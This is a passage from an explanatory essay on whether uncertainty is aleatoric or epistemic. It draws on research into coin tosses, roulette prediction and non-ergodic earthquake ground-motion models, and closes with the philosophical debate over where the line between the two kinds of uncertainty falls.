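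*JUCAL* states that adding columns to a table of data, each a newly measured variable, reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average if the columns are informative, but typically increases epistemic uncertainty. It therefore avoids calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same trade-off when an analyst adds input features to a model.

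### Coin tosses

The concrete example might seem too easy, since nobody thinks of a plant's name as chance. But researchers have also closely measured the coin toss, the textbook example of a chance event.

*Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) treats the toss as a problem in Newtonian mechanics. It describes Joseph Keller's 1986 analysis of an infinitely thin coin that spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. The result depends only on how far the coin turns in flight, which the spin rate and upward launch speed determine. A plot of one against the other shows alternating bands of heads and tails. The bands narrow as the toss becomes more vigorous.

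According to Science News, a typical toss lasts half a second and the coin's edge moves at 3 metres per second. A coin with a radius of 12 millimetres would then turn about 20 times. An extra half turn swaps heads for tails, so a 2.5% change in the spin or the flight time is enough to change the result.

The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper. Texas Public Radio's *The not so random coin toss* (2004) reports his finding that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), the machine could produce heads every time. The machine controls the launch instead of measuring it, but its consistent results imply that the landing depends on little besides the launch. So although the variance of a coin toss is 0.25 for someone who knows nothing about the launch, it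 is close to zero for someone who knows the launch exactly.

People do not launch coins so consistently. In "Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss" (2007), Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery studied what a forecaster can predict from the starting side and one feature of the launch. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model step by step. The model can be pictured with an arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top. During flight, the coin's angular momentum, a measure of its rotation, keeps a fixed direction, and the arrow circles around that direction at a constant angle ψ. In a perfect end-over-end flip, ψ is 90° and the arrow points upward for exactly half of each circle. Most human flips also spin the coin somewhat around the arrow, which tilts the circle so that the starting side is up for longer.

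The forecaster doesn't know how far round the circle the coin will be when someone catches it. If every point is equally likely, the probability that the coin lands on its starting side is

p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot² ψ)

for ψ between 45° and 90°. This gives 0.502 at 85°, 0.510 at 80° and 0.608 at 60°. At 45° or below the coin only wobbles and never turns over.

Diaconis and colleagues filmed 27 flips with a high-speed camera to find typical values of ψ, and from these their model predicted about 51% same-side landings. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that telling 51% from 50% with any confidence by counting results would take about 250,000 tosses. Diaconis has said that a casual observer might notice the difference after about 10,000, which is a looser standard. Filming 27 flips was therefore far less work than counting, though the estimate was only as good as the model.

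Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 types in sequences of about 100, caught them by hand, and recorded which side was up before and after each toss. They filmed their sequences as a check. Of 350,757 tosses, 178,079 landed on the starting side, or 50.77%, with a 95% interval from 50.60% to 50.94%.

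Only 50.01% of the same tosses landed heads, so anyone who had recorded just heads and tails would have seen a fair coin, however many tosses they collected. Karl Pearson's 24,000 tosses in the nineteenth century and John Kerrich's 10,000 in the twentieth could not reveal the bias, mainly because neither man recorded the starting side. Detecting it required recording the starting side as well as the outcome.

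However, the gain in certainty was tiny. The table compares what different forecasters would know about a single toss. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and the last column compares each forecaster's variance with 0.25, the variance for someone who knows nothing.

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of landing on the starting side | Variance left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
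| Nothing | – | 0.2500 | 0% |
| Starting side | 50.8% | 0.2499 | 0.02% |
| Starting side and who is tossing, averaged over tossers | differs by person | 0.2497 | 0.14% |
| Starting side, and that the tosser is the most biased of the 48 | 60.1% | 0.240 | 4% |
| Starting side and a launch angle of 60° | 60.8% | 0.238 | 5% |
| Exact launch, by machine | 0% or 100% | about 0 | about 100% |

The third row uses Bartoš and colleagues' estimate of the spread between people. Individual rates of same-side landings ran from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the bias tended to shrink with practice. Their model estimates a same-side rate of about 51.5% for a beginner, and they suggest that around 10,000 tosses might nearly eliminate the bias. A person's probability is therefore not quite fixed, and an old record of their tosses may mislead. The participants also knew the hypothesis, so Bartoš and colleagues can't rule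 out that some steered their coins, though they think it unlikely. Excluding the four people with the highest rates lowered the overall same-side rate only to 50.6%.

Even this small reduction in uncertainty is worth money. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would gain $19 on average. A casino makes about $27 from the same stakes at single-zero roulette.

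### Roulette

Roulette is a better test of how much a forecaster can learn by measuring, because casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball is moving. Small and Tse (2012) used this interval in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*. The ball circles the rim of a sloping track while the wheel below turns the other way. Friction slows the ball until it drops from the rim, always at the same speed if the table is level. Someone who times the ball and the wheel can therefore calculate where each will be when the ball reaches the metal deflectors further down the track. The ball then bounces off a deflector and across the ridges between the pockets, and Small and Tse treated this last stage as chance.

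Small and Tse first timed the ball and wheel by hand as each passed a fixed point. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials, which would return 18% on the money bet, compared with an expected loss of 2.7% for a random bettor. If 13 in 22 were the true success rate, the measurements would have removed about 3% of the variance in whether the ball lands in the chosen half. But 22 trials are too few to show that. Small and Tse give a p-value below 0.15, and by a direct calculation a random guesser would get 13 or more right about 22% of the time. They also named the exact pocket three times, which is harder to attribute to luck because a random guesser would do so only about 2% of the time.

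Next they mounted a camera above a casino-grade wheel, took about 90 images a second, and compared their predictions with the results of 700 spins. Chance alone would put the ball in the predicted pocket about 19 times. It landed there more often, outside the range that chance would produce 99% of the time. It landed in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before the predicted one significantly less often than expected by chance, probably because it would have had to bounce backwards to get there. Of the 37 positions relative to the predicted pocket, 30 had counts within the range that chance would produce 90% of the time, compared with about 33 expected if the measurements were useless. The camera gave a gambler an edge, but left most of the uncertainty about where the ball would stop.

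Much of the remaining scatter came from the deflectors and the ridges. Small and Tse modelled the deflectors as a continuous ring, although they say that including each one's actual position would be fairly straightforward. The scatter they assigned to chance thus included effects they could have measured. Whether any scatter would remain after every possible measurement depends on chaotic and quantum limits, which their experiment didn't approach.

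A gambler could also measure the tilt of the table. On a tilted wheel the ball tends to leave the rim on one side, which makes its path easier to forecast. Small and Tse recount that the mathematician Edward Thorp, writing in 1969, thought a tilt of 0.2° was enough and found it on about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied. Thorp claimed an expected return of 15% on such wheels, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer. Small and Tse say casinos could erode the advantage with minor adjustments to a wheel's friction or level, and a gambler would then have to measure the wheel again.

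## How did earthquake hazard analysts reduce variability they had called aleatoric?

For decades, earthquake engineers pooled recordings of shaking from many places and treated all the scatter as chance when they estimated the hazard at a building site. Much of the scatter turned out to come from differences between places. Those differences stay the same from one earthquake to the next, so an analyst can learn how a place differs by studying it.

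### The scatter called sigma

A ground-motion model is an equation that predicts how hard the ground will shake at a site, given the earthquake's magnitude, the distance from the fault and the stiffness of the ground. Modellers usually describe stiffness by the average speed of shear waves in the top 30 metres. They fit the equation to past recordings. Because no single place has many recordings of strong shaking, they have traditionally combined recordings from geologically similar regions around the world (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021, *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*).

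The equation predicts the natural logarithm of the shaking. The residual is the recorded logarithm minus the predicted one, and sigma is the standard deviation of the residuals. A difference of 0.69 in the logarithm is a factor of two in shaking, so with a sigma of 0.70, about two-thirds of recordings fall between half and double the equation's median prediction.

To build a hazard curve, an analyst multiplies the yearly rate of each earthquake that could affect the site by the chance that it would exceed a given level of shaking there, then adds up the results. Sigma controls how likely an earthquake is to shake the site much harder than the median. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues point out in *Application of Single-Station Sigma and Site-Response Characterization* that even a small cut in sigma can markedly lower the estimated hazard at the very low probabilities that matter for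 nuclear plants.

Using sigma this way requires the ergodic assumption, that variation across many places equals variation over time at one place. Anderson and Brune (1999) questioned this assumption in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*. They observed that sigma came mainly from comparing many stations in a few well-recorded earthquakes, whereas a hazard analyst needs to know how much the shaking at one site varies over many earthquakes. Similarly, comparing a hundred commuters' journey times on a single morning is a poor way to estimate how much one commuter's time varies from day to day, because most of the spread comes from where the commuters live.

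### Rocks that should have fallen

Precariously balanced rocks in the Mojave Desert prompted the challenge. Anderson and Brune show one at Lovejoy Buttes, about 15 km from the San Andreas fault, in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a conference paper that summarises the argument. Brune estimated that a horizontal acceleration of a little over 0.4 g would topple it, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The balanced rocks in the area are around 10,000 years old and have therefore stood through numerous earthquakes on the fault. Yet US hazard maps from 1996 gave accelerations of 1.2 to 1.6 g close to faults, which the ground should exceed about once in 2,475 years.

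The toppling accelerations were close to the average that ground-motion models predicted for a magnitude 8 earthquake on the San Andreas. Wesnousky's 1986 maps, which used the average prediction without scatter, agreed reasonably well with the rocks. Anderson and Brune therefore suspected that the scatter was the problem. If the shaking in each earthquake is drawn independently from the whole spread described by sigma, the strongest shaking is likely to be more extreme the more earthquakes there are, so the estimated maximum keeps rising over thousands of years.

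Analysts tested this reasoning with a thought experiment. A site lies 15 km from a fault that produces only identical magnitude 8 earthquakes, so the site shakes the same way every time. Before the first earthquake, the ground-motion model correctly describes the analyst's uncertainty. After recording that earthquake, the analyst knows how the site will shake in every later one. All the uncertainty was therefore epistemic, although the standard calculation treats it as aleatoric.

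Anderson and Brune report that the acceleration with a 10% chance of being exceeded over 50 such earthquakes is about 1.6 g under the ergodic assumption, but about 0.87 g if the shaking repeats. (Their stated median of 0.36 g and sigma of 0.43 give lower values, about 1.2 g and 0.62 g, but the first is still about twice the second.) With the same median and sigma, the rock has about a 60% chance of surviving one earthquake. Its chance of surviving ten is about 0.6% if the shaking varies independently from one earthquake to the next, but stays at 60% if the shaking repeats, because a rock that survives the first earthquake then survives them all.

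The rocks are only indirect evidence, and Anderson and Brune list three other explanations. Engineers may have poorly calibrated the link between peak acceleration and toppling. The rocks may happen to stand where the shaking was weaker, though Anderson and Brune thought this unlikely. Or magnitude 8 earthquakes on the San Andreas may shake the ground less on average than the models predict, which would remove much of the conflict without reclassifying any uncertainty. No instruments had recorded such an earthquake there, so nobody could check this last explanation.

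Anderson and Brune also proposed that aleatoric uncertainty should cover only what changes at a site over time, which for repeated earthquakes on the same fault means changes in the rupture itself. The rock between fault and site and the soil beneath the site are the same each time, so their effects are knowable and uncertainty about them is epistemic. They called this rule an "absolute standard", whereas the SSHAC committee and the National Research Council panel thought the division depended on the model. Anderson and Brune guessed that the truly aleatoric standard deviation, at least for large earthquakes, was below 0.15, and said that experiments would have to settle it.

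### Taking the residual apart

Seismologists could test the idea once they had many recordings from the same stations. If a station's recording of an earthquake has a residual of 0.8, the shaking was e^0.8, or about 2.2, times the median prediction. An analyst can divide that 0.8 into parts.

- The source term measures whether earthquakes in that part of the fault system usually shake the ground harder than the global average, for example because they release more stress.
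- The path term measures whether waves travelling from there to the station usually lose less energy than average.
- The site term measures whether the ground at the station usually amplifies shaking more than other ground with the same stiffness figure.
- The remainder is whatever is particular to this earthquake and this recording.

Recordings from other earthquakes make the division possible. An analyst estimates the site term roughly by averaging the station's residuals over many earthquakes, after subtracting the part that each earthquake caused at every station. A path term requires several earthquakes from about the same place. If the parts are independent, their variances add:

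σ² = σ²(source) + σ²(path) + σ²(site) + σ²(remainder)

An ergodic analysis treats all four variances as aleatoric. Analysts who estimate only the site term remove σ²(site), and the square root of the remaining variance is called single-station sigma. A fully non-ergodic model also removes the source and path variances, leaving only the remainder as aleatoric.

Site terms can be large. *Site-Specific PSHA* (Aristizabal, Bard and Beauval, 2022) reports a site term of 0.51 for very rapid vibrations, with a period of 0.05 seconds, at a station in a deep sedimentary basin near Thessaloniki, Greece. At that period, the ground there typically shakes about 1.7 times as hard as the model predicts, even after allowing for its softness. An ergodic analysis would treat that factor as random variation that might not recur.

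In *Repeatable source, site, and path effects on the standard deviation*, Lin, Chiou and colleagues (2011) estimated how much each of these effects contributed to the variability of ground motion in Taiwan. They used 64 shallow earthquakes recorded at 285 sites, each with at least ten recordings. Earthquakes had sampled most sources and paths only once, so the researchers estimated the variances of those terms from how similar the residuals were for neighbouring locations. For peak acceleration and five periods of vibration, single-station sigma, the standard deviation with the site held fixed, was only 9–14% smaller than the total. When they also held the path fixed, the standard deviation was 39–47% smaller, which Lavrentiadis and colleagues round to about 40%.

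The repeatable effects accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance that analysts had attributed to chance. Knowing the site alone would have explained at most a quarter of that variance. This supports Anderson and Brune's main claim, but not their guess of 0.15. Removing the repeatable effects from a model with a sigma of 0.70 would still leave a sigma of about 0.4.

Estimating how much of the variance is repeatable is much easier than estimating the terms for a particular place. If modellers divided California into 5 km squares and gave each one a source, a path and a site term, they would have about 60,000 numbers to estimate from perhaps 10,000 recordings, which is too many to estimate separately. Lavrentiadis and colleagues describe the usual remedy, Gaussian process regression, which assumes that nearby places have similar terms. The modeller then has to estimate only about ten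 numbers that describe how the terms vary across the map. The terms become fairly well known near stations and past earthquakes but stay uncertain elsewhere.

### The same total until site data arrive

Relabelling part of sigma as epistemic doesn't make a forecast more precise. Lavrentiadis and colleagues expect ergodic and non-ergodic models to have about the same combined aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because both rest on the same information. For the same reason, Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues expect almost no net effect on the average estimated hazard when an analyst moves the site term from aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty.

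For example, if sigma is 0.70 and the remainder is 0.42, a cut of 40%, the repeatable part has a standard deviation of 0.56, since 0.42² + 0.56² = 0.70². For simplicity, the example assumes that only one fault threatens the site and that one number, the site's offset, combines the source, path and site terms. The table gives the chance that an earthquake will shake the site more than twice as hard as the ergodic model's median.

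| What the analyst knows about the site | Standard deviation used | Chance of exceeding twice the median |
|---|---|---|
| Only magnitude, distance and ground stiffness | 0.70 | 16% |
| It is an average site | 0.42 | 5% |
| It runs 0.56 high | 0.42 | 38% |
| It runs 0.56 low | 0.42 | 0.1% |

An analyst who has split sigma but has no data from the site must average over every possible offset, which gives 16% again. Using 0.42 and assuming that the site is average gives 5%, which is too low by a factor of three unless data from the site support the assumption. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues therefore allow the smaller sigma only if the analyst knows the site term accurately or includes its uncertainty in the hazard calculation.

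Until data arrive, the split changes the forecast for many earthquakes but not for a single one, which is how this result fits with Anderson and Brune's. If the full 0.70 varies independently from one earthquake to the next, the chance that at least one of ten exceeds twice the median is 83%. If the offset is fixed but unknown, the chance is 47%, because a site with a low offset keeps it through all ten. Anderson and Brune say that the distinction matters where the period of interest is long compared with the time between earthquakes, as it may be for moderate earthquakes or on very active faults. When exceedances are so rare that a second one hardly matters, the two calculations nearly agree.

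Data from the site then reduce the overall standard deviation. In the example, one recording of an earthquake on the fault lowers it from 0.70 to 0.54, and ten recordings lower it to 0.44. Further recordings can lower it only to 0.42.

Great earthquakes are too rare for analysts to wait for ten of them, so they hope to estimate site effects from small ones. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Quantification of Uncertainties for Conducting Partially Non-ergodic Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2021), supports this with recordings from KiK-net, a Japanese network. Its estimates of site effects were stable across different types of earthquake zone. When expressed as the strength of each frequency in the shaking, they didn't depend on magnitude or distance. But soft soil absorbs more energy in strong shaking, and estimates from weak shaking don't account for that.

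### Simulated earthquakes

Seismologists can repeat an earthquake in a computer simulation, as the Anderson and Brune thought experiment imagined. In *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026) used 206.7 million simulated records from CyberShake, a project that computes how seismic waves travel through a three-dimensional model of the crust beneath southern California. The records cover 335 sites and 8,358 rupture scenarios. Each scenario has a fixed magnitude and rupture geometry, and the project simulated it about 84 times on average, varying where the rupture started and how far each patch of the fault slipped.

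This design allowed Zhao and colleagues to split the aleatoric part into primary aleatoric variability, which is the scatter among runs of the same scenario, and secondary aleatoric variability, which is the difference between scenarios that their model's path and site terms don't explain. They say a "perfect" model of the same type could in principle reduce the secondary part to zero, so they call it aleatoric even though they regard it as reducible. They describe the primary part as irreducible within their modelling framework.

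The analysts trained their model on half of the scenarios at 268 sites and tested it on the rest. For new earthquakes at familiar sites, the typical error was 0.413 log units, compared with 0.664 for the ergodic model. For new earthquakes at new sites, it was 0.448, compared with 0.657. The primary variability sets a floor of about 0.34 on the error of such forecasts. When they trained the model on only 400 scenarios instead of 4,179, the error at new sites rose only from 0.448 to 0.459. Using about ten times as many earthquakes of the same kind therefore reduced the error very little, which is consistent with reading "irreducible" as "not reducible by more data of the same kind".

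That minimum variability depends on what the model leaves out. Zhao and colleagues studied vibrations with a period of two seconds, which CyberShake computes from the physics of the rupture without adding random noise. Someone who knew the full slip pattern of a simulated earthquake could therefore repeat the calculation and get the same shaking. Adding the slip pattern to the model as a variable would remove nearly all of the primary scatter in the simulations. Nobody can measure the slip pattern of a real earthquake before it happens, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on better prediction of how faults rupture.

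The labels also change with the analyst's task. When predicting a future earthquake, Zhao and colleagues treat all of the leftover variability as aleatoric. But their model can also interpolate, estimating the shaking at places without instruments in an earthquake that other stations recorded. They write that variability within an earthquake is then epistemic, because more recordings can reduce it. Their formulas, however, keep the within-earthquake terms in the aleatoric spread and remove the terms that all stations in an earthquake share. Either way, some scatter that counted as aleatoric before the earthquake no longer does once stations have recorded it.

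The effect on risk estimates can be large. Zhao and colleagues simulated damage to a synthetic power network in a magnitude 6.7 earthquake beneath Los Angeles. The ergodic model underestimated how many people would lose power because it did not account for the sedimentary basin amplifying the shaking. When they corrected its median but kept its large sigma, the model overestimated the number by as much as a factor of two.

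### What site studies add

CyberShake has hundreds of thousands of simulated records for each site, but an engineer may have no records for a real site. Aristizabal and colleagues examined how much of the gain remains in practice. They estimated the shaking with a 5,000-year return period, a typical standard for critical facilities, at the Greek station mentioned above, one of the most thoroughly studied sites in Europe.

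For rock at the surface, a smaller sigma lowered the estimated shaking, as expected. Replacing the ergodic within-earthquake scatter with a default single-station value cut the estimate by 20–25%, and using values measured at the site cut it by up to 40% at some periods. But the site sits on 196 metres of sediment, so the analysts also had to estimate how the sediment changes the shaking. The methods differed in whether they used recordings or simulations, which reference rock they compared the surface with, and whether they treated the soil's response as proportional to the shaking. At a period of 0.1 seconds, they gave estimates from 0.8 to 1.5 g on rock and from 1.1 to 4.0 g on soil.

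Aristizabal and colleagues conclude that this added epistemic uncertainty may offset the gain from a smaller sigma, and that it is unrealistic for now to promise that site studies will systematically lower hazard estimates. The soil range probably overstates the problem, because its highest values come from methods that assume a proportional response, which the team considers unrealistic for such soft ground in very strong shaking. But the choice among the more realistic methods still matters. In the team's earlier simulations of the same site, two soil-response programs gave peak accelerations of 0.2 g and 0.4 g. The comparison also used a single ground-motion model, so it left out disagreement among models.

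Aristizabal and colleagues suggest that ordinary hazard studies, which describe the soil with one or two numbers, may understate their uncertainty. If so, the added uncertainty about the soil existed before the site study revealed it.

Analysts can also overstate the total by counting the same scatter twice. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues warn that this happens when analysts keep site-to-site variation in sigma and also add epistemic uncertainty about the site term. Liou, Abrahamson and Pretell (2024), in *Approaches to Soil Hazard in Partially Nonergodic Ground‐Motion Models*, found a similar error in common practice, where analysts added the variability of a site's own amplification to a single-station sigma that already included a global value for it. They also argue that the error in simulating soil response should count as epistemic, because a better model would reduce it.

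### Reduction or reclassification?

Someone who holds that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible can reply, as with the concrete stockpile, that the repeatable part of sigma was always epistemic. Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues take this view when they write of "apparent aleatory variability that is in fact an epistemic uncertainty".

This is more than relabelling after the fact, because Anderson and Brune gave analysts a test they could apply in advance, which was whether an effect would recur if the same earthquake happened again. They used it to predict that much of sigma would prove repeatable, and Lin and colleagues later found that it was. Treating a fixed property of a site as if it varied randomly between earthquakes also gave wrong numbers, as the ten-earthquake example shows, and correcting that mistake required no new data from the site.

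But the reply is little help to someone who has only a hazard study. An engineer who thought no data could reduce the study's aleatoric sigma would have seen no point in installing a seismometer, though recordings from the site would have reduced the uncertainty. Pooling more recordings in the old way would have left sigma about the same, so "aleatoric" can still mean that more data of the same kind won't reduce the uncertainty. Analysts reduced sigma by sorting recordings by place and then collecting more at the site being studied.

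It is also unclear whether analysts have finished separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Stafford, in *Variability and Uncertainty in Empirical Ground-Motion Prediction*, writes that the two terms mean different things to people who use them routinely in earthquake hazard and risk analysis, and that the generic definitions are inaccurate. In the South African study, for example, analysts took the site term out of sigma. But when they added the response of the shallow ground to the calculation, they followed custom and treated all the uncertainty about that response as aleatoric, because separating the two kinds is difficult. They add that further measurements of the ground could still reduce this uncertainty.

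## Does the line lie in the world or in the analyst's model?

Earthquake analysts reclassified much of sigma from aleatoric to epistemic, though the ground itself had not changed. They may have been correcting a mistake about the world, which is roughly how Anderson and Brune saw it. Or the line between the two categories may have always depended on the analysts' models, and would fall elsewhere in a different model. In that case it is unclear what "irreducible" could mean, because the modeller's choice of label would also determine which uncertainty nobody can reduce.

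### A definition that mentions the modeller

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. They draw the line this way for a practical reason, to identify which uncertainties in a model might shrink.

Suppose an engineer is designing a building and knows that the supplier's concrete has a mean strength of 40 MPa and a standard deviation of 5 MPa. Nobody has poured the columns yet, so the engineer cannot drill into them for samples, as would be possible in an existing building. Further tests of the supplier's concrete will only confirm the mean and standard deviation. The engineer sees no way to narrow the forecast for a particular column and so calls the uncertainty aleatoric.

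Once the column is built, it has a single strength, which the engineer can test by drilling out a core and crushing it. Suppose a core's result typically differs from the column's strength by 3 MPa. One core then reduces the standard deviation of the engineer's estimate from 5 MPa to 2.6 MPa, and four cores reduce it to 1.4 MPa. Just before drilling, the engineer's uncertainty is still 5 MPa, as it was at the design stage, but under the definition it is now epistemic.

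Anghileri and Biondini (2025), in *Bayesian updating of the residual structural performance of existing concrete structures*, did this kind of update on beams from a dismantled 50-year-old viaduct. They took starting distributions for the concrete's properties and the tension remaining in the steel cables from the original design documents, then updated both with laboratory tests. They compared the resulting predictions with a full-scale test in which they loaded a beam to collapse. The concrete's strength had been a matter of chance for the viaduct's designers. Anghileri and Biondini remark, citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that engineers may find it hard to tell which kind of uncertainty they face.

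Under this definition, an engineer with a drill and one with no hope of getting one should give the same column different labels. The label then describes the engineers' prospects as much as the column. Li and colleagues, who regard Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's article as seminal, avoid this problem by holding that only epistemic uncertainty "belongs to the observer", while aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the structure. But a column that already exists has a single strength, so it has no scatter. The scatter is in the supplier's output, and someone has to decide that this output is the right group to put the column in.

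### Labels that change with time, scale and question

*On the Treatment of Uncertainties and Probabilities in Engineering Decision Analysis* (Faber, 2005) explains that uncertainties can change type over time and with the scale of the model. The column is an example of change over time, as is a coin toss that the National Research Council panel describes in its review of the SSHAC guidance. The uncertainty about heads or tails is all aleatoric before the toss, and the same amount of uncertainty is all epistemic after the coin has landed but before anyone looks.

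When the coin lands, something in the world does change, because the coin now has an upper side that someone could look at. That supports the idea that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty really differ. But the launch had already largely determined the result, so someone with a good enough camera could have called the uncertainty epistemic while the coin was still in the air.

An engineer who designs one building with concrete from a new supplier treats the concrete's mean strength as a fixed number that tests could estimate, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. A committee writing a national design code has to cover thousands of buildings with concrete from hundreds of suppliers. It can reasonably treat the differences between suppliers as chance variation across the buildings, which testing any one supplier won't reduce.

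The label also depends on which quantity the analyst wants to know. In an email exchange published as Kaizer (2020), *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributed a "true" aleatoric uncertainty to the sensor itself. The risk analyst Scott Ferson objected that random noise in a sensor is epistemic, because it obscures the thing being measured and averaging repeated readings reduces it. If a thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 2°C, the average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Averaging therefore reduces the uncertainty about the temperature, but an analyst predicting the next reading still faces the full 2°C scatter. Ferson eventually granted that, on close inspection, the labels become "relative rather than absolute" and depend on which measurements the analyst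 has in mind.

Analysts face the same difficulty in computer simulations of nuclear plants. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one such method has a deterministic structure and nearly all its inputs are deterministic too, which makes it hard to judge which input uncertainties to treat as aleatoric.

### Two models of the same crust

The National Research Council panel argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model. Geologists know little about the faults that cause earthquakes in the eastern United States. They can use a random-source model, in which earthquakes occur by chance and are equally likely to strike anywhere in a zone, or a fault model, in which the zone contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain position, orientation, length and state of stress. By the panel's account, the mean hazard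 curve and the total uncertainty about future earthquakes would be about the same in both. The epistemic part would be much larger in the fault model, because uncertainty about particular faults replaces what the random-source model treats as chance.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose damaging earthquakes near a site have a known rate of one per 1,000 years in the random-source model. In the fault model, there is a 10% probability that an active fault close to the site causes such earthquakes once per 100 years on average, and a 90% probability that there are no such earthquakes.

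| | Random-source model | Fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Median yearly rate | 0.001 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of the yearly rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one earthquake next year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one in 50 years | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Chance of at least one in 1,000 years | 63% | 10% |

An analyst with the random-source model has no epistemic uncertainty about the rate and no reason to look for a fault. An analyst with the fault model has a great deal, and could reduce it by digging a trench to look for signs of past earthquakes. Yet they would give nearly the same forecast for next year. (The panel also drew conclusions about which summary of the hazard a decision maker should use, since the median and the percentiles depend on the model.)

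The panel thought it reasonable to interpret the probabilities in such models as the analyst's uncertainty about the actual state of the crust, with little or no intrinsic randomness involved. A long record might show how often a 50-year period contains an earthquake of magnitude 6 to 7, and an analyst with no other information can use that frequency as a measure of ignorance about the next 50 years. But whether an earthquake happens soon depends largely on the present condition of the rock near the site, and the analyst uses the frequency because nobody knows that condition. SSHAC had itself called the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "somewhat arbitrary". The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

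The panel also conceded that fixing a class of models gives the distinction some stability. Liou and Abrahamson (2023), in *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, go further. They agree that the classification isn't absolute and that simpler models have more aleatoric variability, but they see no ambiguity once an analyst has selected a model with a certain level of simplification. Their later paper, Liou and Abrahamson (2024), *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, attributes aleatoric variability mainly to physical behaviour that the model leaves out. Epistemic uncertainty concerns whether the model correctly represents the effects it does include. They sort the uncertainties in a ground-motion model into six terms so that analysts count each one exactly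 once. This answers the charge of confusion well, but it doesn't resolve the panel's question of why an analyst should choose one model over another.

The last row of the table limits the panel's argument, because the two models differ by a factor of six over 1,000 years. In the fault model, either every year has the fault or none does, so earthquakes either recur or never happen. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give this dependence as a more important reason to label uncertainties carefully. Epistemic uncertainties can make random events depend on one another, and an analyst who misjudges the type of uncertainty may overlook the dependence. Whether the years share a hidden cause depends on the crust. The two models are interchangeable only for forecasts short enough that the shared cause hardly matters.

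### De Finetti's single kind

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, whom the SSHAC committee cited, held that there is only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. This view would remove the panel's ambiguity. He took a probability to be a person's degree of belief about something that could be observed, such as whether a valve will open. A quantity like the valve's "true" failure probability p can't be observed, so de Finetti needed to explain why analysts find it useful.

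For the new type of valve discussed earlier, the analyst started with the curve Beta(1, 9). The analyst can state beliefs about the next two demands without mentioning p. The probability that the valve fails on both is 1.8%, that it fails only on the first is 8.2%, that it fails only on the second is 8.2%, and that it opens on both is 81.8%. The two middle figures are equal because the analyst thinks the order of successes and failures is irrelevant. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. The probability of a failure on the first demand is 10%, and if it happens, the probability of a second failure is 1.8/10, or 18%.

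De Finetti proved that if an analyst judges a sequence exchangeable however long it runs, the beliefs must have a particular form. The probability of any given series of n outcomes with k failures is

∫ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f(p) dp

for some curve f(p) over the numbers from 0 to 1. This is the two-layer model. The analyst behaves exactly as if each valve had a fixed failure probability p that the analyst doesn't know. Here p stands for the proportion of failures in an endless run of demands, and f(p) expresses beliefs about that proportion.

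So both layers come from a single set of beliefs about valves, and a strict follower of de Finetti can still calculate an aleatoric term. This term is the uncertainty about the next valve that the analyst expects to remain after observing an unlimited number of others. On this account, "irreducible" means only that observing more valves from the same sequence cannot reduce the uncertainty. A second analyst who has X-rays of the valves would not treat them as exchangeable, since the cracked ones are far more likely to fail. That analyst would sort the valves into two sequences, each with its own p, and neither analyst's p would be more "real" than the other's.

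Many engineers find that last step hard to accept, because the proportion of valves that fail doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. An analyst who is sure that 5% fail will make poor predictions if the plant's records show 0.5% over many thousands of demands. A follower of de Finetti can say that the analyst should have started with a wider curve, but would not say that the 5% was false in the way a wrong measurement is.

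### The case for a difference in the world

Frequentists define the probability of an event as the proportion of times it happens in a long series of repetitions. The explosive valve's p is a fixed number that either lies between 0.0015 and 0.012 or doesn't, so a frequentist will not say that it has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

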